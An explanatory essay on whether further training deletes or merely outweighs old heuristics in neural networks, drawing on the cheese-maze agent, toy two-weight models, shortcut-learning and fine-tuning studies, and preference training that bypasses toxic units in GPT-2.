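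### The corner without the cheese

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) used saliency maps to examine one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, apparently the same one. A saliency map marks the parts of an input picture that most influence a network's output. In a maze without cheese, the network went up with more than 80% probability. With cheese in the bottom left, it went right with 69% probability, and the map highlighted a broad area in the top right but gave the cheese very little weight.

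They then tested whether the mouse simply tends to go up. In a maze where it could go up but the step towards the goal was to the left, it went left with 96% probability. A fixed tendency to go up can't explain this, so the network's choice must depend partly on the route.

Trim and Grayston also considered whether the corner might be a stop on the way to the cheese. They put the mouse in the top-right corner and the cheese in the bottom left. If the corner were only a first stage, the mouse should have turned back for the cheese. It went down with about 51% probability and left, towards the cheese, with less than 10%. That counts against the idea, but each of these tests used a single hand-made maze, so the exact probabilities may not be typical.

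### Does channel 55 contain a goal or a location?

When the researchers first described channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese, a forum commenter objected that it might only encode where the cheese is. A record of the cheese's position should change when the cheese moves, however the network uses that record. Editing it would then redirect the mouse without changing its goal, as a false address redirects a delivery driver.

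One of the researchers replied that a motivation must be made of simpler parts. On this view, cheese-seeking is whatever part of the network's computation draws the mouse towards a place that normally contains cheese, so a channel that carries the location of that place is part of cheese-seeking. A collaborator added that different cheese channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, which would mean they do more than duplicate the same location information.

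The commenter seems right about what channel 55 holds. At this depth, information has spread only part of the way across the picture. A pixel in the top-left corner can affect only 25 of a channel's 256 values, and one in the middle can affect 100. If the mouse and the cheese are in opposite corners of a large maze, no single value in the layer can depend on both, so the network can't have computed the route between them yet. The choice to go for the cheese must therefore happen in a later layer.

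Likewise, finding where the network encodes the top-right corner would show that the habit had survived only if that information also pushed the mouse towards the corner.

### Three readings of the evidence

Mini and colleagues believe that the network has several competing goals. One part of it pushes towards the cheese and another towards the corner, and the maze determines which push is stronger. This view fits shard theory, according to which training produces many separate influences on behaviour, each active in certain situations. It also fits the training, where the network could earn more reward by having one tendency to get into the right area and another to go to nearby cheese.

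The best evidence for this reading comes from the top-right vector. Adding it made the mouse more likely to take the corner path in mazes where the cheese was still in view. If the corner mattered only when the network failed to detect the cheese, strengthening the corner signal shouldn't have changed decisions that already favored the cheese. This argument assumes that the vector doesn't change the cheese signal, which seems likely from Turner's description, but nobody has checked it directly.

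The network may instead have a single cheese-seeking process that goes wrong when the cheese is in an unfamiliar place. In training, the routes to the cheese and to the top right were nearly the same, so the network could have learned one process that mixed them up. Channel 121 fits this reading, since it points to the cheese when the cheese is inside the training region, but often to the corner when the cheese is outside it. The false cheese signals also fit, because even a very strong one worked poorly in places where the network had never found cheese. When there is no cheese, the process may still send the mouse to where cheese usually was.

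The mouse still walks to the top right without trouble after the cheese vector has hidden the cheese, which makes this reading harder to defend. A single process would have to use the visible cheese when it is there and a learned expectation of its location when it isn't. One process with those two inputs isn't very different from two processes that share some machinery.

The third possibility is a default direction. The network sends the mouse to the cheese if the cheese signal is strong enough, and otherwise up and to the right. This is the simplest explanation for the cheese vector, since hiding the cheese is enough to send the mouse towards the corner. It also explains why the mouse stops in a dead end below the corner in some mazes, which would be odd if it were trying to reach the corner. But the default can't be to always go up, because the mouse went left in Trim and Grayston's maze.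 A stronger objection is that the top-right vector changes choices even with cheese in view, whereas a pure default should matter only when the cheese signal is weak.

How training could remove the corner habit depends on which reading is right. If the goals compete, the corner pull b is a separate part of the network, and training could in principle delete it without affecting cheese-seeking. If the corner is a default direction, b is active only when the cheese signal is weak, so the network could appear to have lost the habit in every maze where it detects the cheese. If there is only one process, there may be no separate corner mechanism to delete, and training would have to correct the process itself.

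I think the effect of the top-right vector makes a pure default the least likely of the three explanations, but the published experiments don't distinguish competing goals from a single confused process. Mini and colleagues located several channels that carry the position of the cheese and showed that changing them changes where the mouse goes. Nobody has found a part of the network that they could switch off to stop the mouse favouring the corner while it still finds cheese and solves mazes. Subtracting the top-right vector didn't do this, and channel 121 is used for both the cheese and the corner.

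That failure is only weak evidence against a corner circuit. The researchers found the cheese channels by moving the cheese and watching which values moved with it, but they couldn't move the top-right corner in the same way. A corner mechanism could also be spread over many channels, as cheese-seeking seems to be. Even if someone isolated a corner mechanism in the 5×5 network, it would not be a habit that had survived training against it, because that network was trained from scratch.

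## When does training delete an old heuristic, and when does it leave it?

Betley explains the corner habit in the 5×5 network with "a wild guess" that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and then shifted towards the cheese. On this account, the old goal was "not fully purged" when the researchers stopped training, which they did once the mouse always succeeded.

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents for a fixed 200 million steps, which rules out the guess that training stopped once the agents succeeded. But learning can stall while training continues, because an agent that nearly always succeeds makes few mistakes to learn from, so the updates to its weights become very small. The habit may have survived because the later training changed the network too little to remove it.

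### Does the shortcut come first?

In *Complexity Matters* (2024), Qiu, Kuang and Goel trained small networks to classify strings of +1s and −1s. In one task, the right answer was the product of ten particular entries. The shortcut was the product of four other entries, which matched the right answer 90% of the time. Products of many entries are much harder for gradient-based training to learn than products of a few, and the networks learned the shortcut first. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that a simple two-layer image network also learns the shortcut early in training, while its weights for the real cue hardly move from their starting values.

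Qiu and colleagues also used "staircase" functions, which a network can learn piece by piece, with each piece making the next one easier. The networks learned the shortcut and the true cue for these functions at the same time. The maze could resemble this case, since going to the corner and going to the cheese both require finding a route.

Once a network has learned a shortcut, it learns the true cue more slowly, because it already gets most cases right and few large errors remain to drive learning. Qiu and colleagues calculate that if the network already predicts as well as the shortcut allows, the push towards the true cue is 4p(1 − p) times its normal size, where p is the share of examples in which the shortcut and the true cue conflict. That is 36% at p = 0.1 and 8% at p = 0.02.

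### A model with two weights

We can explore what happens to the habit next with a toy model, invented here for illustration. It uses the earlier score with the cheese signal at full strength (C = 1), and training adjusts only a, the weight on the cheese, and b, the pull of the corner. When the cheese and the corner lie the same way, the corner pull helps, and the score for the right path is a + b. When they conflict, the score is a − b. Suppose for now that training minimises the standard loss for predicting the right choice:

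loss = (1 − p)·log(1 + e^−(a+b)) + p·log(1 + e^−(a−b))

Let E₁ be the chance of a mistake when the cues agree, 1/(1 + e^(a+b)), and E₂ the chance of a mistake when they conflict, 1/(1 + e^(a−b)). Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, which gives

push on a = (1 − p)·E₁ + p·E₂

push on b = (1 − p)·E₁ − p·E₂

The push on a is always positive, because more weight on the cheese makes both kinds of mistake less likely. So a grows without limit, though ever more slowly as mistakes become rare. Mistakes in agreeing mazes push b up and mistakes in conflicting mazes push it down. It stops moving when the two kinds of mistake are equally common over the whole of training. Once a is large, E₁ is close to e^−(a+b) and E₂ to e^−(a−b), so the balance becomes

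(1 − p)·e^−b = p·e^b

b = ½·ln((1 − p)/p)

The corner pull therefore tends to 1.95 at p = 0.02, to 1.10 at p = 0.1 and to 0 at p = 0.5. In this model, decorrelation removes the habit only when it is complete, and otherwise just outweighs it. At p = 0.02, the model ends up 49 times as likely to make a mistake in a conflicting maze as in an agreeing one, but agreeing mazes are 49 times as common, so the two kinds produce equally many mistakes on average.

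Qiu and colleagues analyse the same loss and state that the shortcut's term tends to zero as the true cue's term grows without limit. The derivation above contradicts this. The best value of b is ln((1 − p)/p) when a = 0, and it falls only to half of that as a grows. Their statement does hold for the shortcut's relative size, because the ratio b/a goes to zero.

More general results support the derivation. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) covers classifiers that add up weighted inputs, trained on data they can classify perfectly. It proves that the weights grow with the logarithm of training time in the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin. For almost all data sets, the remainder of the weights stays bounded. In the toy model, a grows along that direction and b is the remainder. *Implicit Bias of Gradient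 Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) shows that the remainder settles where an exponential version of the loss is smallest. Here that means minimising (1 − p)·e^−b + p·e^b, which gives the same value of b.

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues holds from any starting point, so it covers retraining as well as training from scratch. With p = 0.1, a model retrained from a strong corner habit (a = 1, b = 3) has b = 1.20 when it solves 98% of conflicts, and a model that started from a = b = 0 has b = 1.12 at the same success rate. Both values approach 1.10 with further training. So we couldn't infer from a corner pull in a finished network that the pull had once been stronger.

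### Why a corner bias can be worth keeping

As long as the corner still predicts where the reward is, a network that ignores it loses useful information. Suppose the cheese is in the same direction as the corner 98% of the time, but is too faint to make out. The best guess is then to go towards the corner. The corner gives prior odds of 49 to 1 that the cheese is in that direction, and whatever the network can make out of the cheese should shift those odds.

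If the network could always detect the cheese perfectly, it would not need the prior, but the prior would also do very little harm, because a large value of *a* would override it. The push to remove the prior comes only from rare mistakes, and at the balance point an equally strong push maintains it.

This weakens Betley's guess, because the corner was still a useful guide in the 5×5 network's training mazes. The conflict share may also be lower than the share of mazes with the cheese away from the corner. Even in those mazes, the routes to the cheese and the corner are the same up to the decision square, so a tendency to head for the corner helps at every fork before it.

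### How long does removal take?

Suppose a toy model starts retraining with an established habit, a = 1 and b = 3, and solves only 12% of conflicts. The table shows how much corner pull remains when the model reaches various success rates.

| Conflicts solved | b at p = 0.5 | b at p = 0.1 | b at p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (start) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 50% | 2.03 | 2.19 | 2.63 |
| 88% | 1.09 | 1.52 | 2.20 |
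| 98% | 0.37 | 1.20 | 2.01 |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 1.11 | 1.95 |

At p = 0.5, the habit keeps more than a third of its original pull when the model solves 88% of conflicts, and about an eighth when it solves 98%. Further training continues to remove it, but slowly. Reaching 98% takes more than five times as long as reaching 88%, and reaching 99.9% takes about 90 times as long. Stopping early can therefore leave part of a habit that more training would have removed. At p = 0.02, reaching each of these levels takes 25 times as long because conflicts are 25 times rarer, and even unlimited training leaves b at 1.95.

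Three of the models solve 98% of conflicts at full signal, but their differences matter when the cheese signal is weak. At C = 0.2, the model retrained at p = 0.5 takes the cheese path 62% of the time, compared with 46% at p = 0.1 and 31% at p = 0.02.

The cheese and the corner are equally attractive when C = b/a, so the mouse can follow fainter cheese as this ratio falls. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied how fast the ratio falls in essentially the same two-weight task. In theory, the shortcut's share of the weights should go to zero, but in their runs it seemed to get stuck, at a higher level when the shortcut was more reliable. They proved that the ratio shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and that it shrinks more slowly when the shortcut correlates more strongly with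 the correct answer. With no correlation, it disappears quickly.

Their explanation is that all examples have a similar loss at the start, so the majority of examples determine the first updates, which build up the shortcut. By the time the network has learned the true cue, the gradients are too small to undo this quickly. In the toy model at p = 0.02, reducing b/a from 0.2 to 0.1 takes about 17,000 times as much training as it took to reach 0.2. Even then, b has hardly changed, so in a maze with no cheese the mouse would head for the corner as strongly as before.

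Nagarajan and colleagues also tested the effect in neural networks. They made two versions of every image, one where an added shortcut matched the label and one where it didn't. They duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates contain nothing new, so any extra reliance on the shortcut had to come from how often each kind of image appeared in training. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut than networks trained on the balanced set, both for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs.

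Larger steps can partly make up for fading gradients. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proved that, for linear models with an exponential loss, increasing the step size as the gradients shrink improves the convergence rate from about 1/log t to log t/√t. At p < 0.5, this would make *a* outgrow *b* sooner, but it wouldn't remove *b*.

### What changes when the agent learns from reward?

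The loss above applies when training supplies the right choice in every situation. But the maze agents learned from reward, so they could learn only from moves they had tried. If the cheese path earns a reward of 1 and the wrong path earns 0, the average policy gradient from conflicting mazes is p·E₂·(1 − E₂) instead of p·E₂. The extra factor, 1 − E₂, is the probability that the agent takes the cheese path.

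Late in training this factor is close to 1, so b settles at the same value as before. Early in retraining, it can slow learning considerably. From a = 1 and b = 3, policy gradient learning at p = 0.5 takes twice as long to reach 88% as learning with the prediction loss. A stronger habit weakens even more slowly at first, because the agent rarely experiences the alternative. If the habit starts at b = 8, the agent tries the cheese path in only about one conflict in a thousand, and reaching 50% takes roughly 140 times as long as with the prediction loss.

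Langosco and colleagues trained with PPO and an entropy bonus of 0.01, which is a small reward for keeping action probabilities spread out. In the toy model, this bonus changes where training ends up. If a wrong turn reduces the reward by r, the best score becomes r/0.01 in both agreeing and conflicting mazes, so a = r/0.01 and b = 0. With r = 1, that score is 100, far higher than training could reach. But a wrong turn in a maze may reduce the reward by only a few per cent, because the mouse can turn back. At r = 0.04, the best score would be 4, which training could reach, and the bonus might then help to remove the pull.

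I don't put much weight on this possibility. Langosco and colleagues rescaled rewards during training, so the effective penalty may be far from 0.04. Also, b would still be above zero if the penalty for mistakes were larger in agreeing mazes than in conflicting ones.

They also used the Adam optimiser, which scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Small gradients therefore don't always produce small steps, so the toy model probably exaggerates how much learning slows down. In the two-weight model, scaling each weight's step separately wouldn't change the resting value of b, because the push there is zero. In a larger network it might lead to a different solution, and Soudry and colleagues note that Adam changes the bias they describe.

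A fixed conflict share also leaves out the effect of the agent's behaviour on which squares it visits. Once the mouse usually takes the cheese path, it seldom enters the branch that leads to the corner, so the network gets little training on those squares and may still favour the corner there.

### What two weights leave out

A real network has many layers. Suppose the corner pull is a product, b = w₁·w₂, where w₁ detects the direction of the corner and w₂ passes the result to the choice of move. Training changes each weight at a rate proportional to the size of the other. If the two start out equal, the pull fades more slowly as both approach zero. If w₂ starts out much smaller, training may bring it close to zero while w₁ hardly changes. By the definitions used here, training would have removed the habit, since the detector no longer affects the move. But the network could quickly relearn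 the habit by restoring w₂.

Mini and colleagues found that a network can also respond differently to different mazes. Suppose half of the training mazes are small, with a conflict share of 0.5, and half are large, with a conflict share of 0.02. A single b would settle at about 0.52. If the network can tell the two sizes apart, which is easy from the picture, b could go to zero in small mazes and 1.95 in large ones. More variety in some situations would then not weaken the habit in others. The 15×15 network could behave this way, because the cheese was unrestricted in its smaller training mazes but always in the top right of its larger ones.

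Experiments by Qiu and colleagues suggest that the main result carries over to at least some real networks. In their 100-neuron networks, some neurons specialised in the shortcut and others in the true cue. When the shortcut was right 90% of the time, the shortcut neurons kept working on the shortcut after the network had learned the true cue. At high correlations, the total weight of these neurons, including their weights into the output, stayed high even after long training. When the shortcut was right about 60% of the time, those weights shrank as the network learned the true cue.

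Part of the evidence from these experiments is about whether the shortcut's value could still be read from the network, which doesn't show that it affected the answer. The output weights are more relevant because they determine how much the shortcut neurons contribute to the answer. The networks were trained on a constant mix of examples from the start, so the experiments don't show what happens when the mix changes after a habit has formed.

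### Does weight decay clear out old habits?

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every training step. It keeps doing this as performance improves and gradients fade, so it can in principle remove a mechanism that the network no longer needs.

The best-known example of deletion comes from research on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later starts to get new examples right. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. After memorising those pairs, the network gradually built a general method based on sines and cosines, but it still did poorly on new pairs while the memorised answers interfered. In a final "cleanup" phase, weight decay removed the memorising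 part, and the network's accuracy on new pairs rose sharply.

Training removed the memorising part here rather than outweighing it, and did so without any conflict in the training data, since memorising and calculating give the same answers on those examples. Varma, Shah and colleagues explain why in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (2023). They call a circuit more efficient if it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, whereas the general method needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are. With enough data, the general method is more efficient, so weight decay shifts the network towards it.

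They also predicted and found the reverse effect. When they continued training a network that had learned the general method, but on a much smaller data set, it went back to memorising. The outcome depended on which circuit was more efficient for the current data, and having already learned the general method was not enough to preserve it.

Training is less likely to remove a corner habit than to remove memorisation, because going up and to the right probably takes only small weights, while finding a small piece of cheese anywhere in a maze probably takes larger ones. If the corner still predicts the reward, a network trained to keep its weights small may do best by using the corner for most mazes and the cheese for the exceptions.

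Nagarajan and colleagues analysed this kind of saving in linear classifiers. They observed that fitting more images with the true features requires larger weights, so a classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for the majority of examples and the true features mainly for the minority where the shortcut fails. The saving depends on a ratio R, the size of the weights needed to fit only the minority divided by the size needed to fit everything. They proved that the shortcut's weight in the widest-margin solution lies between 1 − 2√R and 1/R − 1, on a scale where a weight of 1 would be enough to classify the majority on its own. At R = 0.04 the shortcut's weight is at least 0.6, and at R = 0.9 it is at most 0.11. The widest-margin solution also has the smallest weights that classify every example correctly by a set margin, so a preference for small weights can preserve a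 shortcut.

Weight decay has a similar effect in the toy model. Adding a penalty of 0.005·(a² + b²) to the loss at p = 0.1 gives a = 2.98 and b = 0.85. The corner pull is a little smaller than the 1.10 it would reach without the penalty, but a can no longer grow to outweigh it. However long training lasts, the corner pull is stronger whenever the cheese signal drops below 0.29. At p = 0.5, the corner is no longer useful, so the same penalty helps by continuing to shrink b after the gradients have faded. Consistent with the result at p = 0.1, Qiu and colleagues found that highly correlated shortcuts persisted even with regularisation, the general term for such penalties.

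The maze agents were probably trained without weight decay. The settings that Langosco and colleagues published don't include it, and they used PyTorch, whose standard version of Adam doesn't apply it by default. If so, these networks had nothing comparable to the cleanup phase in grokking. Even with weight decay, the 5×5 network might have kept its pull toward the top-right corner, because its training mazes still rewarded going there.

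## Do retrained networks keep the strategies they stop using?

The maze networks never had a settled corner habit that later training could work against. In other studies, researchers trained a network until it relied on a shortcut or had learned a skill, continued training it on different data, and then looked for traces of what it had learned first. They usually found some, although a trace doesn't always affect what the network does.

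A trace of an old strategy is active if the old cue still changes the network's output, which researchers can test by changing only that cue. If the cue no longer has any effect, the network may still relearn the old behaviour sooner than a network that never had it. The weakest kind of trace is only decodable, meaning that a simple classifier, called a linear probe, can read the old cue from the network's activations, but the cue doesn't influence the output.

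Of the three kinds of trace, only an active one means that training outweighed the habit. In the earlier example where the corner pull is the product w₁·w₂, nothing would pull the mouse towards the corner once w₂ had gone to zero, so the network could have only the other two kinds.

### A box that gives away the answer

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) taught image classifiers a shortcut and then tried to train it away. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes such as planes and cats. They added a small box to some of the training photos, and the box's position gave away the class. They then fine-tuned the networks by continuing to train them on a smaller set of 2,500 new photos without boxes.

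The table shows how the networks did after fine-tuning. For the last column, the researchers kept the box but replaced the photo with one from another class, so a high figure means the network followed the box.

| Photos with a box in the first stage | Learning rate in fine-tuning | Correct, no box | Correct, box in a random place | Follows the box, photo replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | medium | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
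| 60% | small | 75.8% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| 90% | medium | 67.2% | 49.6% | 46.6% |
| 90% | small | 64.7% | 15.3% | 90.7% |

The network in the first row recognises three quarters of the photos without a box, so a test on such photos would not reveal the shortcut. With a box in a random place, its accuracy falls below 24%, so the old cue is clearly still active. If both random choices hit the matching class a tenth of the time, then when the box and the photo indicate different classes, the network follows the box about 82% of the time and the photo about 15%.

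But the fine-tuning never penalized the shortcut, because none of the 2,500 photos had a box. In the two-weight model, an example without the old cue doesn't change b. Brown and Young's maze agents had the same kind of second training stage, so neither result shows that a habit survives training against it.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, made a large difference. When it was high, the fine-tuned networks ignored the box. Lubana and colleagues warn that such large steps probably also distort useful features, which would make fine-tuning little better than training from scratch.

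Fine-tuning also changed the network's reliance on the box when every photo in the first stage had one, even though the shortcut should then have been strongest. Lubana and colleagues attribute this to the networks having learned nothing about the objects themselves. The networks had nothing to reuse on photos without boxes, so fine-tuning had to change them more deeply. The 90% network with a medium learning rate may be a milder case of this. The pattern did not hold in a data set where the cue was a second picture joined to the photo. There, networks with a medium learning rate followed the cue 56% to 61% of the time, however many first-stage photos had it.

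The researchers also tested networks whose weights lay on a straight line between the weights before and after fine-tuning. When fine-tuning used a small or medium learning rate, these networks generally kept performing well on photos with boxes. When fine-tuning had changed how the network used the box, performance dropped partway along the line. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that such a drop always means the networks before and after fine-tuning rely on different mechanisms, but they leave open whether networks with different mechanisms sometimes show no drop.

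### What happens when the old cue is often wrong?

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used corrective data in which the shortcut failed half the time. Their main example is Waterbirds, a set of pictures that combine photos of birds with photos of water or land backgrounds. The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The background matches the bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training pictures, so the conflict share is 5%.

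Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 98.1%, but only 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The researchers then left the earlier layers unchanged and replaced the network's last layer with a new one, trained on held-out pictures in which all four combinations were equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell to 94.2%. The average weights each combination by its share of the original training data, where the background was a useful guide, so relying less on the background lowers the average.

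The method worked because the network had already learned to recognise the birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, an ordinarily trained network classified at least 93.7% of each type of bird correctly. A network trained without any mismatched pictures did equally well, although it scored only 38.4% on its worst combination of bird and background when the backgrounds were present. Both networks had first been trained on a large general collection of photos, which may have taught them much about birds, but the researchers report similar results on other data without that earlier training.

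They also found that the network's scores for a picture were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This is good evidence for the form of the score used in the maze example, where the cheese and the corner contribute separately. Training a new last layer on balanced pictures is also very close to the two-weight model at p = 0.5, which predicts that b goes to zero.

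After this correction, the background seems to have little effect on the answer, so the trace is at most weakly active. The earlier layers still contain the background features, however, because the researchers changed only the last layer. Putting the old last layer back would fully restore the habit without any training.

Retraining the last layer was much less effective against image classifiers' tendency to go by texture where people go by shape. A classifier might call a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant, for example. On pictures where shape and texture conflict, a standard network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on images without their normal textures, which raised the share to only 34.0%. A network trained from scratch on those images reached 81.4%. The retrained network therefore still favored texture, probably because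 much of that preference comes from the earlier layers.

Lubana and colleagues also retrained only the last layer, but on photos without boxes. In the setting of the table's first row, the resulting network still followed the box 57.1% of the time when they replaced the photo. The two experiments differ in several ways, but the contrast fits the idea that corrective data need to contain conflicts, not merely leave out the old cue.

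### Can the network relearn the old skill quickly?

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) first trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to count how often certain letters occur in a string. In the most revealing setting, nearly all the counting examples asked for the letter *a* and only one in 1,000 asked for *b*. They then fine-tuned the network to count only *b*, using strings that often had exactly one more *b* than *a*.

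The network could solve such strings by counting *a* as before and adding one. It seems to have done so, because it did well on the new task only when the test strings had the same relationship between the letters. Jain and colleagues call this small extra step a wrapper because it changes the result of the old skill without changing the skill itself.

To test this explanation, they looked for neurons whose removal would improve performance on the old task. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored the network's ability to count *a*s and worsened its performance on the new task. Removing a few neurons could hardly create a counting skill, so the old mechanism must still have been there. A linear probe could also read the number of *a*s from the network's activations, though this alone would show only that the information was decodable.

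The old skill was active in these networks because the new answers depended on it. The relationship between the letters kept the skill useful.

Jain and colleagues also removed the relationship between the letters, which is closer to decorrelating training. They set the networks' weights by hand to carry out a known counting program, so they could see directly which letters the network attended to. With a small learning rate, the network kept attending to the old letter even when they removed the relationship. It stopped only when the learning rate was larger and the old count didn't help with the new one.

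They then trained the network on its original task again. A control network that had learned only to count *b* needed 4,500 steps to count *a* perfectly, and succeeded only with the larger learning rate. The retrained network needed about 3,000 steps if *b* had been rare in its first training, and between 100 and 1,000 if *b* had been more common. Its head start was therefore modest when *b* had been rare, which is the setting where the old skill looked most like a shortcut.

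Jain and colleagues found something similar in small language models that write children's stories. They trained the models to include features such as plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The table shows the share of stories with a twist during that last stage, for models fine-tuned with the larger learning rate. The control model's first training included no twists.

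| Fine-tuning used against twists | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and "mix and match" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control model | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The second row is the most informative, because that model started at the same level as the control. After 30 steps it wrote twists in 56% of its stories, while the control wrote them in 31%. The corresponding model with the smaller learning rate went from 12% to 44%. Before relearning, the behaviour of these models would not have distinguished them from one that had never learned to write twists.

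These percentages may rest on very few stories. All but one match a count out of 16, and if that was the number of stories, 56% would be nine stories and 31% would be five. A difference of four stories could easily be chance. The training loss, which measures how well a model predicts the text, is firmer evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the fine-tuned models' loss fell to a level that the controls never reached.

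Quick relearning also shows less about habits than about abilities. A model may retain the ability to write a twist without having any tendency to write one. Likewise, a mouse that can quickly relearn to run to the corner isn't necessarily inclined to run there now.

### Toxic text after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a correction that directly opposed the old behaviour. They took GPT-2 medium, a language model from 2019, and trained it to avoid toxic text with a method called direct preference optimization. For each opening passage, the method uses a preferred continuation and a rejected one. Its loss is

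loss = −log σ(β·log P − β·log N)

Here σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. P is the model's probability of giving the preferred continuation, divided by the original model's probability of giving it. N is the same ratio for the rejected continuation. Training raises P relative to N, and the gradient shrinks as the gap between them grows, so this correction also weakens as it succeeds. Training stopped after about 6,000 pairs, when the loss on separate test pairs no longer improved.

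On 1,199 prompts chosen because they lead language models to produce extremely toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Lee and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that had produced this text. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and searched the model for units whose output pointed in the same direction as the probe. Each of the model's 24 layers has 4,096 such units, whose combined output is

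output = Σ σ(x·kᵢ)·vᵢ

In this formula, x is the layer's input, and σ is now the units' activation function. The key kᵢ determines what unit *i* responds to, and the value vᵢ is what the unit then adds to the model's calculation. Some units' values made insults and swear words more likely.

Preference training barely changed the keys and values of these toxic units. It made tiny changes throughout the earlier layers, which together shifted x so that it matched the toxic keys less often. Lee and colleagues conclude that training bypassed the toxic units rather than removing them. To confirm this, they made seven of the toxic keys ten times as large. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, while the model's ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed.

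This case is closest to the example in the first section where a counter-push cancels the corner pull. The model still contains a working mechanism for toxic text, so training hasn't removed it by the definition used here. But the old units now receive less of the input that activates them, so a stronger push isn't simply outweighing them either.

However, making the keys ten times as large is a drastic change. It would amplify even a unit that hardly responds in normal use, so the return of toxic text doesn't show how much these units still contribute when their keys are left at normal size. It would help to test the same change on the original model, or to enlarge seven unrelated keys. Without those comparisons, the experiment shows that the mechanism is intact and easy to switch back on, but it is weaker evidence of how active the mechanism still is.

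The method may also favour this outcome, because it measures both probabilities against the original model and so discourages large departures from it. Lee and colleagues suggest this is why they found tiny changes spread over many layers, whereas Jain and colleagues found small wrappers in specific places. Longer training without this restraint might have changed the toxic units themselves.

### Features left over from early training

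Most of the corrections described so far were short. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) tested whether a long correction would erase the effects of early training. They trained image classifiers for 2,500 passes through the CIFAR-10 photos, but altered the data during the first 1,000. Some networks began with a small part of the data and gradually received the rest. Others began with wrong labels, which the researchers gradually corrected.

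All the networks then trained for 1,500 passes on complete, correct data, and all ended with a training error of at most 0.2%. A network that had the correct data from the start made errors on 14.8% of new photos, compared with 19.2% for one that began with fixed wrong labels, 16.8% for one whose wrong labels changed on every pass, and 23.4% for one that began with too little data. Accuracy on new photos had levelled off, so more training of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. Weight decay, which the researchers used throughout, didn't close it either.

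Igl and colleagues attribute the damage to "legacy features", which are aspects of the input that the network learned to detect early in training and later reused. They predicted that a network would keep old features that were fairly useful for the new data and replace useless ones. To test this, they trained networks on altered data for 700 passes, then on correct data for another 800. They measured how useful the early features were by how well a new last layer could classify photos with them.

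As predicted, early features that allowed only about 30% accuracy did little lasting harm, while features that allowed around 60% markedly reduced final performance. This resembles the exception that Lubana and colleagues found, where fine-tuning changed the networks that had relied completely on the box. A corner bias was fairly useful in most of the mazes described earlier, so this evidence suggests that a network would keep it.

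These experiments don't show that the old behaviour was still active. Igl and colleagues measured how often the networks were wrong, but not whether their mistakes matched the wrong labels from early training. Old features affected the final network, but that may be only because they were poorly suited to learning the new task.

Reinforcement learning has a version of this problem even when the environment never changes. An untrained agent mostly sees situations close to its starting point and reaches others only as it improves, so its training data change. Igl and colleagues propose replacing the network from time to time. A new network with random weights learns to imitate the current agent's choices and its estimates of future reward, and then training continues with the new network. The new network copies what the agent does without taking on the features the agent learned early on.

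The remedy improved average performance on unseen levels in six Procgen games. In one of them, a climbing game, the agents did better on new levels but no better on the training levels, as we would expect if the method mainly improved the features. The researchers left out the maze game because agents in earlier work had hardly improved on unseen mazes after the first moments of training. The gains don't prove that legacy features were the problem because, as Igl and colleagues note, copying a network into a new one of the same design can improve accuracy even when the training data never change.

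### Strategies that do fade

A network can appear to have forgotten a task completely while the old mechanism is still in place. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of a network's ability on one task when it trains on another. Researchers usually detect it by a fall in performance on the old task, but covering up a skill without removing it would cause the same fall. In the counting experiments of Jain and colleagues, accuracy on the old task dropped quickly during fine-tuning, then came back when they removed a handful of neurons.

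In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) give better evidence that a strategy can disappear. They gave small transformers eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. In training, three of the eight images always showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy the label from them, a strategy called in-context learning. Each character also had the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels. Both strategies always gave the right answer.

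The networks first learned to copy labels and then gradually lost this ability, even though their training loss kept falling and nothing in the data discouraged copying. Earlier researchers had stopped after 500,000 training steps, before the ability peaked. Singh and colleagues trained most of their networks for 50 million steps. They saw the same rise and fall in networks of different depths and with different kinds of input.

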